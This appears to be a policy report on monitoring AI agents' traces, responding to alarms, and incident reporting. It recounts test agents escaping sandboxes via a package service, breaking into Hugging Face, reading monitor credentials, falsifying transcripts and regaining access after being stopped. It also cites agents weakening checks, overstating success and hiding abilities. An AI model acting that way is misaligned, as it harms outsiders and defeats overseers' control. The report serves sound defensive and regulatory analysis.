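An operator that keeps complete traces still has to find the few runs in which something went wrong. It can use, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, fixed rules, statistical baselines, probes of the model's internal activity, AI models that read the traces, or human reviewers. It makes sense to use the cheap methods on every run and the expensive ones on runs that look suspicious.

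### Fixed rules over a sequence of events

The manufacturer's guardrails let the forged order through because they checked only the order itself. A rule that also checks earlier events could catch it, for example by raising an alarm whenever an agent orders from a supplier that an agent added in the past 30 days.

Kahani and colleagues tested rules of this kind, based on duties in EU data protection law. Their monitor converts a run into a series of events, such as messages, tool calls and requests for erasure. It labels each event with the personal data and purpose involved, then applies four rules. The agent must have consent before using data for a purpose that requires consent. It must not use data for an undeclared purpose, use more data than the purpose needs, or disclose the data of a customer who has asked for erasure. The monitor blocks any action that breaks a rule.

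Kahani and colleagues ran four agents, for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. They put each agent through 400 conversations designed to provoke a violation and 100 harmless ones. The agents used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, and were set up to comply with every request, so the results reflect the monitor rather than the model's own caution.

Without a monitor, the shop's agent broke the consent rule in every conversation designed to make it do so. Microsoft's Presidio, which recognizes personal data in individual messages, let 98% of these violations through. A marketing email looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it. A simple keyword filter blocked almost every harmless conversation at the bank, because opening an account there requires an identity number. The sequence rules stopped every violation and raised no false alarms.

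That perfect score depended on the data labels being complete and correct. When Kahani and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the labels, up to 12% of violations got through, and when they deleted half, up to 60% did. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate raised false alarms to as much as 16%. Operators should, where possible, base rules on fields that software fills in reliably, such as the tool, the amount and the supplier number.

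Rules take so little computing time that there is little reason not to apply them to every run. In these tests, checking one event typically took about two millionths of a second. But a rule only catches the kinds of misbehaviour its author thought of. For example, the rule about new suppliers would not flag an agent that paid an old supplier twice.

### Statistical baselines

A program can compare an agent's runs with a statistical baseline, so nobody has to predict how the agent will go wrong. If the purchasing agent usually reads between 5 and 20 emails per order, for example, the program could raise an alarm when the agent reads 400 in one afternoon. But as with network traffic, this method often flags harmless runs and can miss harmful ones that look ordinary.

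The operator has to decide how unusual a run must be to trigger an alarm, and can easily underestimate how many false alarms will result. As Gao explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor may check the same run many times. If each check of a harmless run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% over ten checks (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% over 20. A vendor that advertises a 5% false-alarm rate should say whether it means per check or per run, and a law should measure the rate per run.

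The operator also needs enough harmless runs to set the threshold. Suppose it uses the highest score among past harmless runs as the threshold, and wants to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of future harmless runs will exceed it. Gao shows that it needs at least 59 past harmless runs, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. For a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the same calculation gives 598 runs.

These runs have to be independent, so 598 repeats of the weekly filter order would not be enough. Future runs also have to resemble past ones, so a new set is needed whenever the model or tools change. A ten-person firm may never have enough varied runs, in which case its vendor would need to set the threshold using data from many customers.

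### Probes of internal activity

As a model processes text, it calculates many numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained to recognize patterns in them, such as those that tend to appear before the model follows a planted instruction. Because the model has already calculated the activations, running a probe takes very little extra computation, and it can raise an alarm before the agent acts. But only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe, usually the developer or an operator running a downloaded model.

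Researchers often judge probes by how well they rank cases. A ranking score of 0.92 means that the probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one 92% of the time. Gao shows that a probe can rank well and still be useless as an alarm. In one test, a small agent read tool results containing planted instructions, and a probe with a ranking score of 0.92 was used to predict whether the agent would obey them. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

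This can happen because the ranking score averages over all cases, while the threshold depends on the few harmless cases that look most suspicious. If those cases score very high, the operator must set the threshold above them, and most harmful cases fall below it. Thresholds can also fail on new data. In the same test, two other monitors set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 19% and 20%.

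Gao had planned to require at least 40 harmful cases before drawing firm conclusions, and this test had slightly fewer. Results were better on two other datasets, where monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% setting. Such a monitor could be a useful first filter, but an operator that relied on it alone would miss about a third of the target cases.

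The activations that a probe uses are computed from the text the model has processed, so someone with all of that text has, in principle, the same information about the task. Probes are attractive mainly because they may extract that information faster and more cheaply.

### AI models that read traces

An AI model can read the forged quote and flag that the agent then registered the supplier named in it, even if no one has written a rule about suppliers. This makes AI review the most flexible automated method, but its accuracy depends on the kind of misbehaviour.

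In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, traces that human reviewers at METR had already labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task, but only about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its true abilities. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the traces, although different instructions might have changed this. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet adequate where it is essential to catch nearly every case.

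The reviewing model needs precise instructions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a monitor that the research organization Transluce applied to 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The monitor followed written criteria with worked examples and marked difficult cases as tough calls. It classed misbehaviour as severe only if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as hard-to-reverse destruction.

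In a public collection of sessions, Transluce found that agents severely weakened checks on their work without permission in 1.9% of cases and severely overstated their success in 1.8%. In its own staff's sessions, the rates were 0% and 0.1%. The two groups used agents differently, so an operator cannot safely assume that misbehaviour rates measured elsewhere apply to its own agents.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detected misbehaviour better when they could read a model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions, and that longer chains of thought usually made misbehaviour easier to detect. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere had already described the method as promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties on which monitoring depends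 are weakening, so operators should retest a monitor whenever they change the model it checks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warns that some training methods that may improve safety could also make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Regulators should therefore be wary of ordering developers to train a model until its chain of thought no longer triggers alarms, because this might make the model harder to monitor without improving its behaviour.

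### Human reviewers

A human reviewer can find out things that are not in the trace, for example by phoning the purchasing officer to ask whether she wanted a new supplier. But a one-megabyte trace contains roughly 170,000 words, which would take a person about 11 hours to read, so a reviewer with ten minutes sees only the steps that the monitor has picked out.

The monitor should therefore show the reviewer the original text of those steps as well as its own summary. Hall and Thompson report that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the traces from the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Someone who read only its summaries might conclude that nothing was wrong.

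Reviewers also need an agreed definition of misbehaviour. Kahani and colleagues had an AI model judge 251 violations using only the text of the law. The model agreed with their classification 99% of the time on excessive use of data, but only 71% on consent. Human reviewers would probably disagree about consent too, unless their employer had told them what counts as consent.

### OpenAI's layered system

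OpenAI combines several of these methods to monitor its internal coding agents. In March 2026 it said that a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking covered 99.9% of their traffic. The monitor could read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and the system sent more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes.

OpenAI found that its agents could be too eager to work around restrictions to complete a task. Some tried to upload files to the public internet. After hundreds of automated requests for the time, one agent told the user to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI attributed this to confusion. It had found no sabotage and no agent pursuing goals beyond its task.

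The monitor had also flagged every problem that employees had reported independently. Employees are most likely to notice obvious problems, however, so this shows little about whether the monitor catches subtle ones. Critics also asked whether a company should rely on its latest model to monitor agents built on the same model, since both could have the same faults. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team replied that the team reviewed each run several times with different models, including older ones.

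By October, OpenAI had a system with four automated layers, which it described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Activation probes come first, then a model reviews the run, an agent investigates it, and a further automated investigation follows before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has testers try to defeat the monitors. Simulated attacks are a better test than employees' reports because they can include misbehaviour that nobody would have noticed by chance.

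In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI lists monitoring alongside fixed tests and audits that deliberately search for problems, and acknowledges that each has shortcomings. It also said in March that the 0.1% of traffic outside its monitoring came mainly from custom or local setups. Although that share is small, unusual setups may be riskier than ordinary ones.

Gaps in coverage can be much larger. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls to sub-agents, as well as traffic from outside its Claude Code tool. At the manufacturer, the sub-agent read the forged quote, so a monitor with the same gap would have recorded only the sub-agent's recommendation to use the new supplier.

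Monitoring is also limited by how much people can review. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical frontier laboratory might monitor its agents. In their reconstruction, people review only a minority of cases in depth, and the monitoring runs about 30 minutes behind the agents. Carlucci and colleagues question whether this is adequate given how fast agents work and how much code they change.

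### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organization's agents make 100,000 runs a day, two of which are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 1.9 harmful runs (2 × 0.95) and about 500 harmless ones (99,998 × 0.005).

At ten minutes each, the false alarms take 83 hours to review, more than a full day's work for ten people. Only about one alarm in 264 is real, so a reviewer who handles 48 a day would see a real one roughly every five or six working days and might well dismiss it out of habit. This is a familiar problem with banks' money-laundering alerts.

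A second stage can greatly reduce the number of alarms people have to review. If a more capable model rereads every flagged run and keeps 90% of the real alarms but only 2% of the false ones, 1.9 × 0.9 = 1.7 real alarms and 500 × 0.02 = 10 false ones remain. People can review these roughly 12 alarms in two hours.

The drawback of adding the second stage is that more harmful runs get through. If there are two harmful runs a day, or 730 a year, the first stage alone would miss about 37 of them, and the two stages together would miss about 106.

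The calculation also assumes, probably optimistically, that the two stages make mistakes independently, so that the second stage is as accurate on flagged runs as on runs in general. A harmless run that looks suspicious to one model may also look suspicious to another, especially if the models are similar. If the second stage kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, people would have to review 100 false alarms each day. Operators should measure the second stage's accuracy on runs that the first has flagged.

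| Setup | False alarms a day | Harmful runs flagged a day | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 5% false-alarm rate | 5,000 | 1.9 | 833 hours |
| One monitor, 0.5% false-alarm rate | 500 | 1.9 | 83 hours |
| Two stages, second keeps 20% of false alarms | 100 | 1.7 | 17 hours |
| Two stages, second keeps 2% of false alarms | 10 | 1.7 | 1.7 hours |

Hall and Thompson measured their AI reviewers at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is common in research. At this scale, that rate would produce enough false alarms to occupy more than 100 people full-time.

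The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how often agents misbehave. If 2% of runs were harmful, close to the rates in Transluce's public collection, the single monitor with a 0.5% false-alarm rate would flag 1,900 harmful runs a day and 490 harmless ones. About four in five alarms would be real, even though the monitor was no better. A law should not use this share to measure a monitor's quality, because that would favour operators whose agents misbehave more.

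### The cost of reading every trace

AI companies charge for text by the token, a unit of about four characters. A one-megabyte trace is about 250,000 tokens, so 100,000 traces a day come to 25 billion. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, having a model read them all once costs $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. That is about 900 times the cost of storing a year's traces. A firm with 100 traces a day would pay $25 a day.

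Investigating an incident can cost far more per trace. METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis in the Hugging Face case, according to Hall and Thompson. That is roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 traces, although the money also paid for analysing other files. Many of the traces were millions of tokens long.

An operator can cut the cost by reading a random sample of runs. Reading 5% of them costs $1,250 a day and gives the operator less than a 5% chance of catching any particular harmful run. If there are two harmful runs a day, however, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one within a month. Sampling is therefore a good way to learn that agents are misbehaving, but it is unlikely to stop a given fraud. A law can allow operators to read only a sample, provided they record everything.

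Tiering usually gives better protection for the money. Suppose a cheap model that costs $0.10 per million tokens reads every run, for $2,500 a day. A better model, at $1 per million, rereads the most suspicious 2% for $500 and a random 1% of the rest for about $250, to check for what the cheaper model misses. The total is about $3,250 a day, compared with $25,000 if the better model read everything.

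*Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weaker monitor got better at catching a stronger agent's misbehaviour when it had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more if the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. The extra computing uses up part of the saving from using a cheaper model, so an operator should compare the cost of a whole review, not just the price per token.

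Operators can also sort runs into tiers by what the agent did. The manufacturer could have the better model read every run in which an agent adds a supplier or changes a bank account, but only a sample of the runs in which it checks stock. This is more dependable than relying entirely on a cheap model to flag suspicious runs, because the tool calls show which runs could have caused serious harm.

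### Requiring a method or a measured result

A law could require a particular monitoring method, such as having an AI model review every run that spends money. An inspector can check this easily, but an operator could comply with a monitor that never raises an alarm. The grid standard has a similar weakness, since it requires a detection method without specifying how well it must work.

A law could instead require a result, such as catching at least 90% of harmful test runs while flagging no more than 0.5% of harmless ones. It would need both figures, because a monitor that flags nothing would meet the 0.5% limit.

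The operator could measure the monitor's catch rate by planting harmful cases in a copy of the agent's environment. For the purchasing agent, these might be various kinds of forged quotes. If the monitor caught 29 out of 29 independent cases, the operator could be 95% confident of a catch rate of at least 90%, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. If the monitor missed one, the operator would need 46 cases in total for the same confidence. Even a fairly small vendor could do this, since it could run the test once for all customers with the same setup.

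But the result would apply only to misbehaviour like that in the test. Companies that chose their own test cases could choose easy ones, and most kinds of agent have no accepted set of cases. The Frontier Model Forum recommended in January 2026 that researchers develop standards for measuring how well chains of thought can be monitored. Without such standards, a single national pass mark would be premature.

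Measured results would be useful even without a pass mark. METR suggests that they could help decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. They could also help decide what the agent may do. If the manufacturer's monitor misses a third of forged quotes, the manufacturer should not let the agent register suppliers unless a person independently checks each supplier.

The independent evaluators that monika_j and Hobbhahn propose could do the measuring at frontier laboratories. These evaluators would also test whether the monitors are trustworthy, and could check whether alarms lead to proper review, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests.

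Some information must come from developers because operators cannot measure it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls for independently verified reports on how much step-by-step computation models can do without writing anything readable. The more of this computation a model can do, the less a monitor may learn from its chain of thought. Verifiers could interview employees and rely on a whistleblower channel, so developers would not have to reveal their models' designs.

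For now, a law should require a basic monitoring method and reports of measured results. Operators would apply fixed rules to every run above the permissions threshold, and have a model read every run that uses the most dangerous permissions. They or their vendors would report the share of runs covered (including sub-agents), the share of test cases caught, and the false-alarm rate per run. They would repeat the tests after any change to the model, the tools or the monitor. Once regulators had comparable results from similar agents, they could set pass marks for the riskiest uses, such as changing prescriptions or paying new suppliers.

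## Acting on an alarm and reporting what happened

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two weeks earlier, a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents taking the same test, but the staff on call let the test continue. A rule that requires monitoring therefore also has to cover how organizations respond to alarms.

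### The warnings at OpenAI

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated environments) without internet access, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents could still install software through a shared internal service, Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents used it to leave each other messages and eventually to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

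| 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message, during a training run | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the service | No recorded response that day |
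| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Staff on call traced an alarm to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Had overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests |
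| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers | No alarm |
| 13 July | Copied private source code from Hugging Face | No alarm |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Used internal logins in unusual ways | A security tool raised an alarm |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Were still working on the test | Responders began stopping the runs |

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

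The agents took data from Hugging Face about 45 days after the team's observation in May, about two weeks after the June alarm, and a little over five days after the July security incident. OpenAI's next alarm came 8 days and 7 hours after the first data left Hugging Face, and responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alarm.

Detection delay is the time from the start of misbehaviour until someone who can stop it finds out. In June this delay was quite short. The alarm came at most 28 hours after the agents gained administrator access, and the people who investigated it could have recommended stopping the test. A faster monitor would not have changed their decision.

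In May and early July, information did not reach the right people. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July incident did not understand the significance of the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the staff on call had identified it in June. Each group may have had a reasonable explanation for what it saw, but together the observations showed agents repeatedly getting around the limits of their sandboxes.

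This account of the response comes from OpenAI alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, examined what the agents did, mainly between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes.

### Monitors that were not running

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The 99.9% coverage it had reported in March applied only to internal coding agents. A law should therefore require organizations to calculate coverage as a share of all agents that can use tools, whatever their purpose.

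OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because some agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and discussed whether to continue. But OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident specifically to catch this kind of behaviour, so its success on the old traces is weaker evidence of how it would handle something new. The early warning would also have helped only if the responders had stopped the test this time.

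The scale of the incident made it hard to investigate. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The changes were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the test's automatic scorer, not people. Still, those transcripts could have misled a responder who relied on them alone about what an agent had done. This is a strong reason to keep a second record that the agents cannot alter.

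All of this happened during testing before release. The test revealed a dangerous ability, but it also gave the agents a chance to use that ability on another company. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during such tests.

The versions that customers use may be safer. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A monitoring duty that began at release would have missed the more dangerous version.

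### Knight Capital's unread emails

Ordinary software can cause the same kind of trouble much faster. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital was using new code to send orders to the stock market. A technician had installed it on seven servers but not on the eighth, where the new orders activated an old, faulty function.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened at 9:30. The first arrived at about 8:01, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

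In the first 45 minutes of trading, the faulty server sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Its staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too.

Knight needed someone responsible for reading the emails and a rule to stop trading before looking for the cause, rather than a better detector. OpenAI had people investigating its June alarm within a day. Knight would have needed a much faster response, so no single time limit will suit every kind of agent.

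### Block, pause or review afterwards

| Response | What happens to the forged order for air filters | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The monitor refuses the order before it reaches the supplier | Actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or deletions | Every such action has to wait for a check |
| Pause | The agent stops after adding the new supplier, and the purchasing officer decides whether it may continue | Suspicious sequences in which no single step is clearly wrong | Work stops, perhaps half-finished |
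| Review afterwards | The order goes through, and the officer cancels it that afternoon | Actions that someone can cheaply reverse | It comes too late if the damage takes minutes |

The choice should depend mainly on whether someone can undo the action and how long they have to do it. Blocking is technically feasible for many agents. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In early experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked, though this was again a test on a known incident.

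Pausing an agent safely takes preparation. If someone stops the purchasing agent after it has ordered the filters but before it has updated the stock database, another run may find the stock still low and order 60 more. The operator should decide in advance where the agent can safely stop, and the trace should show which steps remain. Agents also need a way to stop on their own. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for help or stop when a task seems impossible.

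### Who may stop an agent, and how fast

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That averages about five a minute, so if a responder took half an hour to act, roughly 150 more actions would occur in the meantime.

OpenAI has since set time limits for responding to alarms. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alarms page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of these severe alarms is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Pausing when unsure is a better default for any agent that could do serious damage.

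On 19 July, even a pause half an hour after the alarm would have made a difference, provided it covered the agents involved. They read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alarm. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, so the means of stopping agents should be on systems that the agents cannot reach.

A 30-minute delay would have lasted through two-thirds of the Knight Capital disaster. When an agent can do most of its damage before anyone reads a message, the first stop has to be automatic. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants severe alarms to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

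The person on duty should be able to pause an agent without asking the team whose work would be delayed. Restarting it should need approval from someone else, who should first know what went wrong. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July after blocking the route it had found, but agents got back on the internet just after midnight through a different weakness in the same service.

Stopping the runs may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents running on another model found keys and code left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it then found another copy in light use and shut it down on 29 July. An up-to-date inventory would have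 made that copy easier to find.

The manufacturer's purchasing officer may be the only person who knows whether an order is genuine, but she will not be awake at 3 a.m. So the vendor should be able to pause the agent outside working hours, and the manufacturer should decide when to restart it. An operator that tests its monitor with forged quotes can also test this arrangement by giving the people on duty no warning and measuring the time until the agent stops. A law could require operators to report this time along with the monitor's catch rate.

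### What a wrong stop costs

An operator that pauses an agent at every alarm will mostly interrupt harmless work. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs a day, a single monitor raised about 263 false alarms for every real one. If each wrong pause costs £20 in delay and staff time, the operator spends about £5,260 to stop one harmful run. That is too much if the typical harm is a forged order for £2,280, but it could be well worth paying if the agent can leak a customer database.

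Adding the better of the two second stages reduced this to about six false alarms for each real one, or £120 per harmful run stopped, which makes pausing worthwhile even for the filters. The operator could also pause the agent for only a minute at first, which does almost no harm to a purchasing agent's work. A second model would check the trace during that minute, and a person would be alerted only if that model also flags the run.

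The trade-off is different for an agent that pages doctors, because pausing it wrongly could hurt a patient. A hospital could instead restrict the agent to its most basic function and have a person take over the rest. The hospital should decide this before the agent goes into use, because a responder with a few minutes to act cannot work out which wards depend on the agent.

Stopping the June test would have been a fairly small setback for OpenAI, because it could have run the test again later. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. People on call may see the disruption from an unnecessary stop more clearly than the harm from failing to stop, especially if colleagues complain about the delay. Managers should therefore not penalize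 staff for reasonable stops that turn out to be unnecessary.

### Reporting duties and their deadlines

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's models on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

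Developers can learn from victims about incidents their own monitors missed, and can help victims limit the damage by reporting what they find. An organization's first duty should be to tell whoever owns the affected systems, even before it can fully explain what happened. Existing AI laws focus mainly on reports to government.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
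| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it, to the AI Office | Serious incidents involving their most capable models | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches |
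| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the most capable models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours |

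Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. The European rules allow the first report to be incomplete. Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation until it has told the authorities. This sensibly protects the evidence, but like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, it has no practical effect before December 2027.

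Incidents can easily fall outside the definitions. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. One category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

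A similar attack might count as serious harm to property under Article 73, but the article applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the main model in this case was an unreleased research prototype. Article 73 would not cover the fraud against the manufacturer either, because the manufacturer's purchasing agent is not a high-risk system.

In July, OpenAI published its involvement a day after discovering it, well within 72 hours, so the deadlines were not the obstacle. A duty to report the earlier warnings might have mattered more. If the break-in of 5 July had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the agents took data from Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, nine days after they took it. A regulator might not have understood the warning in time, but someone at OpenAI would have had to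 write down what the agents had done, and might have asked other teams what they had seen.

A better threshold would depend on what an agent did, even if nobody was harmed. A developer or operator should report when an agent:

- gains access that nobody gave it
- acts on an outsider's systems without permission
- evades monitoring or falsifies its records
- keeps working after someone has ordered it to stop

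This threshold needs limits, because agents often misbehave in small ways. An organization with two harmful runs a day would file 730 reports a year, and a regulator overseeing thousands of such organizations would be overloaded, like a reviewer with too many false alarms. The regulator could require organizations to report attacks on outsiders within 72 hours and to summarize minor events every three months. A small operator could report to its vendor, which would combine similar cases from all its customers.

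Each report should say when the first sign of the problem appeared, when the first alarm went off, when a person understood the problem, when the company stopped the agent, and when it warned those affected. A regulator could then calculate delays across many incidents and see whether companies generally struggle more with detection or with response.

### Near misses and independent investigations

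Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that collecting both helps investigators study individual cases and find patterns across many. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts prepared for the state's governor in 2025, recommended that adverse events involving AI be reported too. A near-miss system would have accepted reports of the warnings of May and June.

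People report their own mistakes more readily if they do not expect punishment. In the US, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. AI regulators could offer similar protection for near misses that a company reports quickly. The protection should not cover attacks that harm outsiders, because a company could then escape the consequences of its negligence by reporting the attack.

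A report filed within days rarely explains why an agent misbehaved. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI had found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their environment for weaknesses when their normal tools failed, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. A law should require an early report, which mainly helps contain the current incident, and, by a later deadline, an explanation of the cause, which can help prevent another.

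A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out what a thorough outside investigation should cover. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, the investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, which parts of training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. An investigation like this could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts first.

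There would be plenty of cases to report. METR had already documented 44 incidents at leading developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, although most were presumably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood could investigate that attack only because OpenAI invited them. METR acknowledges that it knew it might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents and compel companies to provide documents and testimony. They point out that no US agency now has both the legal mandate and the expertise to do this. Such a body would be expensive to staff and would have to choose its cases carefully. But it could investigate companies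 that refused to cooperate, and it would not need their goodwill to investigate the next incident.

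## Privacy, trade secrets and the security of the records

An investigator who obtains an agent's traces also obtains whatever private information the agent read. Suppose a hospital clerk tells a scheduling agent to move Thursday's heart patients. The agent reads the staff rota, the patients' records and their messages, then offers each patient a new date. An investigator who obtains the trace of that task can read the same information.

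A network log would show that the agent's machine contacted the appointments server at 14:05. The agent's trace would show that the consultant is off sick, that one patient cannot come on Mondays because of chemotherapy, and that the clerk approved 14 changes in ten seconds.

### Passwords and trade secrets

Traces often contain passwords too. *Soei* (2026), a study of record-keeping for coding agents, examined 45 sessions from one developer's computer. Of about 102,000 records, 1,326 contained text that looked like a password or other credential. Only 44 of these were instructions from a person, and the rest were the agent's messages and tool calls. This happens because agents repeat secrets and pass them into commands. Deleting a password from the clerk's instruction could therefore leave several copies elsewhere in the trace.

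An agent's traces can also reveal a company's working methods. In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) tested whether outsiders could use traces to reconstruct the private instructions behind an agent's work, such as formulas and thresholds. Across 75 specialized tasks, models completed an average of 68.0% of the steps without the instructions and 76.5% with them. With instructions reconstructed from traces, they completed up to 73.7%, about two-thirds of the gain. Rewriting the traces to hide key details removed the gain from reconstruction and, by the researchers' measures, preserved the evidence an auditor needs. Since rewriting alters the record, a company should share the rewritten traces and keep the originals for investigators.

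### Conflicts with privacy and employment law

Data-protection law in the EU and Britain requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to delete it when they no longer need it. A monitoring rule, however, requires them to keep traces in case something turns out to have gone wrong. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a report on agents by the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, says organizations should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful later. Critics could object to storing traces on the same grounds, since most traces will never be needed.

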